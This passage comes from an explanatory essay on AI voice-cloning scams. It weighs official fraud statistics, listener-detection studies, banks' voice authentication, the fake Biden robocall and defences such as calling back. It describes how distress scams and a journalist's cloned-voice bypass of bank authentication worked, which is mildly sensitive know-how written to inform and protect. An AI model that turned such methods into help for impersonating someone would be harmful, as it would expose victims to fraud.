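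The 2024 figure was $2.7 million, from 357 complaints, according to CyberScoop. It must include scams with and without AI, because IC3 wasn't tracking AI yet. If the 2025 figure is also a total, losses nearly doubled in a year when all losses reported to IC3 rose by 26%. If it covers only AI-linked scams, the increase was even larger. Some of the rise may be due to a change in definition, since CyberScoop described the 2024 category as scams targeting older people and the FBI mentioned no age limit for 2025. Two years of figures can't show how voice cloning affected a scam that is much older than the technology.

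The Federal Trade Commission, which counts fraud separately from the FBI, announced that people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, out of about $16 billion lost to all fraud (FTC, 2026). Of the $3.5 billion, nearly $1 billion went to scammers posing as businesses and about $920 million to those posing as government agencies. The remaining $1.6 billion or so went to scammers posing as anyone else, from a grandson to a new romantic partner. The FTC didn't give a separate figure for family and friends in its announcement, so its totals can't fill the gap in the FBI's.

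### How often scammers really clone a voice

Sceptics argue that frightened people hear the voice they expect to hear. Siobhan Johnson, an FBI spokesperson, told Karimi that a distraught parent often won't question whether the voice is real. She also said the FBI had seen no rise in fake kidnappings since the new AI tools appeared.

Ferraro's earliest example of a cloned relative gives the sceptics some support. In February 2020, a lawyer in Pennsylvania nearly wired $9,000 in bail money for his "son" and stopped only when his real son phoned. He believed he had heard a clone, but good cloning tools were much rarer then, so he may well have heard an ordinary impostor.

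The sceptics also argue that the scam never needed AI, and they have better evidence for this. In March 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam that allegedly took more than $21 million from elderly people in over 40 states. The IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) reproduces the prosecutors' description of the method. Callers in and around Montreal claimed to be a grandchild under arrest after a car crash. Others posed as the grandchild's attorney and often told the victim that a gag order barred them from discussing the case. Someone posing as a bail bondsman then came to the victim's home to collect the cash.

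In that description, prosecutors didn't mention AI or voice cloning. The alleged calls ran from the summer of 2021 to 4 June 2024, when Canadian police searched several call centres and caught many of the defendants on the phone to elderly people in Virginia. For more than a year before the searches, anyone could have bought a voice-cloning service for about $5 a month. Prosecutors may have left cloning out of their description, though it would have been a striking detail to omit. The charges remain allegations, and one defendant, caught in Nicaragua, pleaded not guilty in March 2026.

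A call centre also has practical reasons not to clone voices. To clone a grandchild's voice, the callers must identify the grandchild and find a recording for every name on their list, whereas they can use the sound of a young person crying on a bad line with any family. Cloning makes more sense when one voice can be used on many victims, as in the Crosetto calls, or when a single victim controls millions, as at Arup.

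Those who take cloning more seriously reply that official counts understate the losses, because most victims never report a fraud and many can't tell that a voice was fake. The Canadian case supports the claim of underreporting. One group allegedly took $21 million over roughly three years, or about $7 million a year, while IC3 counted $2.7 million in distress-scam losses for the whole United States in 2024. Police searches interrupted the group's calls halfway through that year, but many victims must still have told nobody, or told someone other than the FBI.

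The FTC has estimated that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026). That is almost 16 times the $12.5 billion reported. Multiplying the FBI's $5 million for distress scams by 16 gives $80 million, a serious loss for the families concerned. But the same adjustment would raise the losses from every other kind of fraud too, so distress scams would remain a tiny share of the total unless their victims are far less likely than others to report the crime.

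The counts are therefore a minimum for distress scams, but not necessarily for cloning. Whether a complaint mentions AI depends on whether the person who filed it believed AI was involved, and that person may suspect AI where there was none or fail to notice it. The FBI emphasizes only the second error. It notes that total investment losses were over $8 billion, far more than the $632 million linked to AI, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. The same gap would appear if most investment scammers weren't using AI.

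Surveys reach people who never file a report, but they don't solve this problem. The best-known one, from McAfee, is the origin of the claim that one in four people have experienced an AI voice scam. That quarter includes people who only knew someone else who had. One victim may have dozens of friends and relatives, so counting acquaintances makes the crime look much more common than it is. More importantly, respondents had to judge for themselves whether a voice was AI, which is the point in dispute. McAfee also sells security software, so it has an interest in people worrying about these scams.

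Another popular McAfee figure comes from its tests, in which a three-second clip was enough to produce a clone with an "85% match" to the original speaker, Arshad reports. Like the software scores for VALL-E, this figure measures resemblance. It doesn't measure how many criminals use such clips or how many parents would believe the clones.

A survey by Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls, has the same problem. Ferraro cites its estimate that 26% of people in the UK received a call with a cloned voice in the 12 months before late 2024. Most of the scams concerned banking and finance, and his example is a caller who pretends to be from the tax authority. Few people would recognize a tax inspector's voice, so the caller wouldn't need to copy anyone in particular, though a synthetic voice might help the caller hide an accent or make more calls.

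Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance asked Americans about scams in general and found that 12% of those in 2025 involved AI or a deepfake, according to Arshad. That is well above the 2% of IC3 complaints that mention AI, but it isn't limited to voice cloning and still depends on what victims noticed. Police searches could provide much better evidence, because investigators can examine the software on the callers' computers. After the searches around Montreal, prosecutors reported people making phone calls but no cloning software.

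## Whether people and institutions stopped trusting voices

Fraud victims can rarely prove that a voice on the phone was synthetic. Researchers who run listening tests know which voices are synthetic because they make the clones themselves. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether people can still tell who is speaking from the voice alone. Raskin expected that they would no longer be able to in 2023.

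People who talk about a collapse of trust in voices may mean that listeners can't tell a clone from a real person, that banks no longer accept a voice as proof of identity, or that people doubt genuine recordings. Someone who falls for a clone has trusted a voice too much, which is the opposite of the mistake people make when they dismiss a real recording.

### What listeners can hear

A scammer impersonating a relative needs a clone that sounds like that relative, not just like a human being. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether clones could do either. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings of each person. Then 304 people listened to pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial.

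When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two people with similar voices. The clones therefore sounded much more like the people they copied than natural soundalikes did.

Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. That is better than guessing, but they missed about four in ten clones even though they were listening for fakes.

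Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners came closer to guessing. They cloned 40 voices, also with ElevenLabs, from about four minutes of speech each. In one experiment, 50 British listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings "human", a difference small enough to be chance. Another 50 people heard the same voices mixed with 40 artificial ones that weren't copies of anybody. They labelled 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and 39% of the invented ones "human".

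Each voice spoke a single sentence. The team removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned speech, which took away clues that listeners might have used. They also regenerated sentences with audible faults. A criminal can do the same with a recorded message, but not during a live conversation.

For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans the openings of 16 scam calls about bank accounts, taxes and prizes. Two men had recorded half of them, and commercial AI voices read the same scripts for the rest. The participants correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as reliably worse than random guessing.

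That description is misleading. Participants could also answer "unsure", which Bhatti and colleagues counted as a mistake, so someone choosing at random among the three answers would score 33%. They also calculated sensitivity, which separates the ability to hear a difference from a habit of favouring one answer. It was about zero, meaning that participants couldn't tell the voices apart but did no worse than guessing.

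Many participants said they took an "um", a pause or a stumble as a sign that the speaker was human, but the researchers had written the same stumbles into both versions of each script. The AI voices were stock voices, so participants did not have to judge whether they knew the caller. Every caller was reading out a scam, so correctly identifying a voice as human would not have protected anyone.

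None of these three teams tested familiar voices, telephone audio or people under stress. Bhatti and colleagues came closest by including urgent speech and some background noise, but their participants knew it was a test and had no money at risk.

Evidence on familiar voices is limited. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor known to the participants. The participants recognized the clone as fake only 37% of the time, although they too could answer "no idea". Knowing the speaker didn't seem to help much, though people usually know a professor's voice less well than their own child's.

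The evidence on stress is weaker still. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders, and the task didn't generally make them worse at spotting the clones. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tried to influence the emotions of 47 listeners and found no overall effect on detection. Neither experiment resembles being told that your child has been kidnapped, and ethics committees are unlikely to approve one that does.

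### Voice checks at banks

Cloned voices can fool automated systems as well as people. In February 2023, shortly before Harris's warning, the journalist Joseph Cox got past the voice authentication at Lloyds Bank in Britain. In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, he wrote that he had cloned his voice for free by uploading about five minutes of his recorded speech to ElevenLabs. The bank's automated system asked for his date of birth and then told him to say "my voice is my password". He played the clone from his computer, and the bank let him see his balance and recent transactions.

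Cox needed several attempts. The system rejected the clone until he had ElevenLabs read a longer text, which made the rhythm more natural. He was also breaking into his own account, with audio he had recorded for the purpose. A thief would need recordings of the victim and the victim's date of birth, though neither is hard to find if the victim hosts a podcast.

Lloyds replied that it had never seen a synthetic voice used for fraud against its customers, and that voice authentication had significantly reduced telephone banking fraud. The reply has some merit, because the usual alternative is to ask for personal details, which criminals can often buy. Voice authentication may still be an improvement on that, even if a determined person can break it. Cox himself thought most customers were probably better off with voice authentication while synthetic-voice fraud was rare.

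The bank's advertising is harder to defend. Lloyds told customers that a voice is like a fingerprint, but *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) rejects this comparison because voices are not unique biometric imprints. Lloyds also promised that its system would recognize a customer with a cold or a sore throat. To do so, the software must accept imperfect matches, which could also let a cloned voice through.

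At a Federal Reserve conference in Washington in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told bankers it terrified him that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the central bank's top regulator, suggested that they might work together on new ways to verify people's identities.

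Altman's "some" implies that other institutions had given voiceprints up or never used them. But several banks went on using or even introducing them well after Cox's break-in:

- Bank of Ireland announced in May 2024 that it would add voice authentication, as part of an upgrade costing more than €34 million, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*.
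- Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, still offered it in November 2025, but only to customers who met its criteria. A man whom it turned away complained to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which sided with the bank in 2026. The ombudsman described voice recognition as one of several security measures and noted that it doesn't work for everyone.
- Another Irish bank, AIB, tells customers on an undated page, AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, that they can replace security questions with a spoken phrase. The phrase is "My Voice is my Password", the one Cox's clone had to say.

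Elsewhere, banks have added checks beyond the voice. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes bankers who acknowledge the threat from cloning and are working on stronger verification. In October 2026, Italian banks explained their countermeasures against cloned voices to Il Sole 24 Ore in *Voice cloning e banche* (2026). Five days earlier, McConvey (2026) had reported in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that criminals using AI impersonation had taken €95 million from the bank Fideuram.

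Banks have mostly treated the voice as one weak signal among several, which is a sensible response to Cox's experiment but not to Altman's claim that AI has totally defeated voice authentication. It's hard to say which gives the more accurate picture, because neither Altman nor Lloyds said how often attacks succeed. Cox's experiment showed that a clone can get through, but not whether that happens once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

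### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters there began receiving a recorded call in Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote in it. Barrington and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people received the call. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the 40-second recording with ElevenLabs for Steven Kramer, a political consultant, who paid him $150.

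On 22 January, about a day after the fake Biden recording went out, the state attorney general's office said that the voice appeared to be artificial and that it was investigating. This fake was easy to expose because thousands of people had heard the same recording, the message was a strange one for a president to send to his own supporters, and Biden's staff could deny it at once. A mother who gets a distress call can't check it with others who heard it.

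The legal response was also quick. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company involved in the calls, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024). On 8 February it released a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). In it, the FCC confirmed that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

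The FCC (2024) announced in a press release that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The law firm Wiley explained more carefully in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remain legal within the limits that already applied to other artificial voices. A company can still use an AI-generated voice to call customers who have agreed to it.

The ruling weakens Harris's claim that the law didn't cover this kind of imitation. The FCC was interpreting a law more than thirty years old, so a robocall like Kramer's was arguably already illegal when Harris spoke. But Harris and Raskin were talking about a voice filter in an app, which a law about telephone calls doesn't cover.

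The penalties also had less to do with cloning than one might expect. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which would have been an offence with any voice. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, paid $1 million. New Hampshire charged Kramer with about two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognize it. Other would-be imitators can therefore learn very little from the verdict about what would go unpunished.

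### Doubt about real recordings

Once people know that fakes are common, someone caught on tape can call the tape a fake. Researchers call the benefit of this excuse the liar's dividend. The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about real scandals and then about a politician's invented response. Politicians who falsely claimed that the story was misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. The claim worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The team didn't test audio on its own, so it is unclear how well the excuse would work against a voice recording.

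For audio, the best evidence comes from an online game in which players hear a clip and decide whether it's real. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, compared 472 people who played in 2021 with 1,768 who played a newer version. Players wrongly called 27% of the real clips fake in 2021 and 36% in the newer version. The share of fakes they caught fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%.

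Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech but haven't become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The first claim is better supported. Players who answer "fake" more often should catch more fakes by chance, but these players caught slightly fewer. They had probably become both more suspicious and less able to hear the difference, as one would expect when fakes improve. Speech from products like ElevenLabs was the hardest to spot, at 61.3%.

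The results of this game may not carry over to everyday life, because the players chose to take part and knew they were hunting for fakes. Some of the real clips in the newer version came from a collection that didn't exist in 2021, so they may simply have been harder to judge.

Lavan and colleagues also found an effect that could explain much of the change. In two experiments, they mixed the same 40 real recordings with different kinds of fakes. Listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the fakes were invented voices that were fairly easy to spot, but only 62% when the fakes were clones. A single session with good fakes was enough to make people doubt genuine speech. The players in the newer game may have grown suspicious in the same way while playing, then gone back to trusting their relatives afterwards. But as good clones become common, people may start to doubt real voices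 in everyday life too.

Outside the laboratory, people have also made the opposite mistake of believing a fake recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* describes a synthetic recording that portrayed a Maryland high-school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school system put him on leave, and police guarded his home because of threats.

Opinion surveys don't settle how much people trust a voice on the phone. SC Media UK's *British banking customers express concerns over AI deepfake security* reports on one of the more recent surveys, in which 69% of British bank customers doubted that their bank could detect AI impersonation. Digidentity, which sells identity checks, commissioned the research, and the questions concerned banks' security, including selfie checks. More than half of the respondents also thought that text-message codes were no longer enough. These answers seem to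 reflect a general worry about fraud, and people with that worry can still believe a phone call from someone who sounds like their daughter in distress.

### Calling back

Training people to recognize cloned voices by ear doesn't work well. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that short training can reduce uncertainty without closing the gap. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but not how well they could identify them. Müller and Choong's players improved with practice, from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen. But they learned immediately after each clip whether they had been right, and people don't get that feedback during a scam call.

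Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking and asking open-ended questions. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 77% for clips of unrehearsed speech and 57% for clips of someone reading aloud. Following the advice takes little effort, and a stranger may also give a wrong answer. But the clones in that follow-up were generated from typed text. A scammer who uses voice conversion speaks spontaneously, so the cloned voice includes real hesitations.

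Hanging up and calling the person back removes the need to judge the voice. The check depends on who answers a known number, so it works equally well against a perfect clone and an ordinary impostor. It also defeats a faked caller ID, as long as the victim dials a number they already had. Seth (2026) recommends it in *When your voice is no longer proof*, after describing a case reported in Kolkata in August 2026. A 67-year-old man heard what sounded like an acquaintance, Ajoy, asking for money for a relative in hospital. He sent 95,990 rupees within an hour and then contacted the real Ajoy, who knew nothing about the request.

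The weakness of this method is that victims may pay before they check. Perkin's parents and Del Mastro had also paid before they reached the real person, while DeStefano heard from her daughter in time. Scammers try to prevent an early check by telling victims to stay on the line or by inventing a gag order, as the callers in Montreal allegedly did. A callback can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a teenager not picking up.

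Relatives can try to guard against such calls by agreeing in advance on a password that anyone calling with an emergency has to give. Software can't work out the word from a recording of someone's voice. But a frightened parent has to remember to ask for it, and then refuse a caller who sounds like their sobbing child and can't answer. There don't seem to be any published trials showing how often people manage this, or whether families with a password lose less money. The evidence for callbacks is stronger because they have exposed real frauds, but those cases don't show how many people think to call back before they pay.

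Banks slowly changed their procedures after the early warnings. Families have had good advice for years, but the man in Kolkata still trusted a familiar voice on the phone, as most people would have in 2019. His case suggests that trust in familiar voices has not collapsed.

Better figures exist for a measure that targets the payment rather than the voice. India has a national helpline for online fraud and a system for stopping suspicious transfers. Seth reports that by the end of June 2026 the system had helped save more than 111 billion rupees across 3.28 million complaints. That total covers every kind of online financial fraud, and India doesn't count voice cloning separately. The system also depends on victims reporting the fraud quickly, which they can't do until they realize the caller was an impostor.
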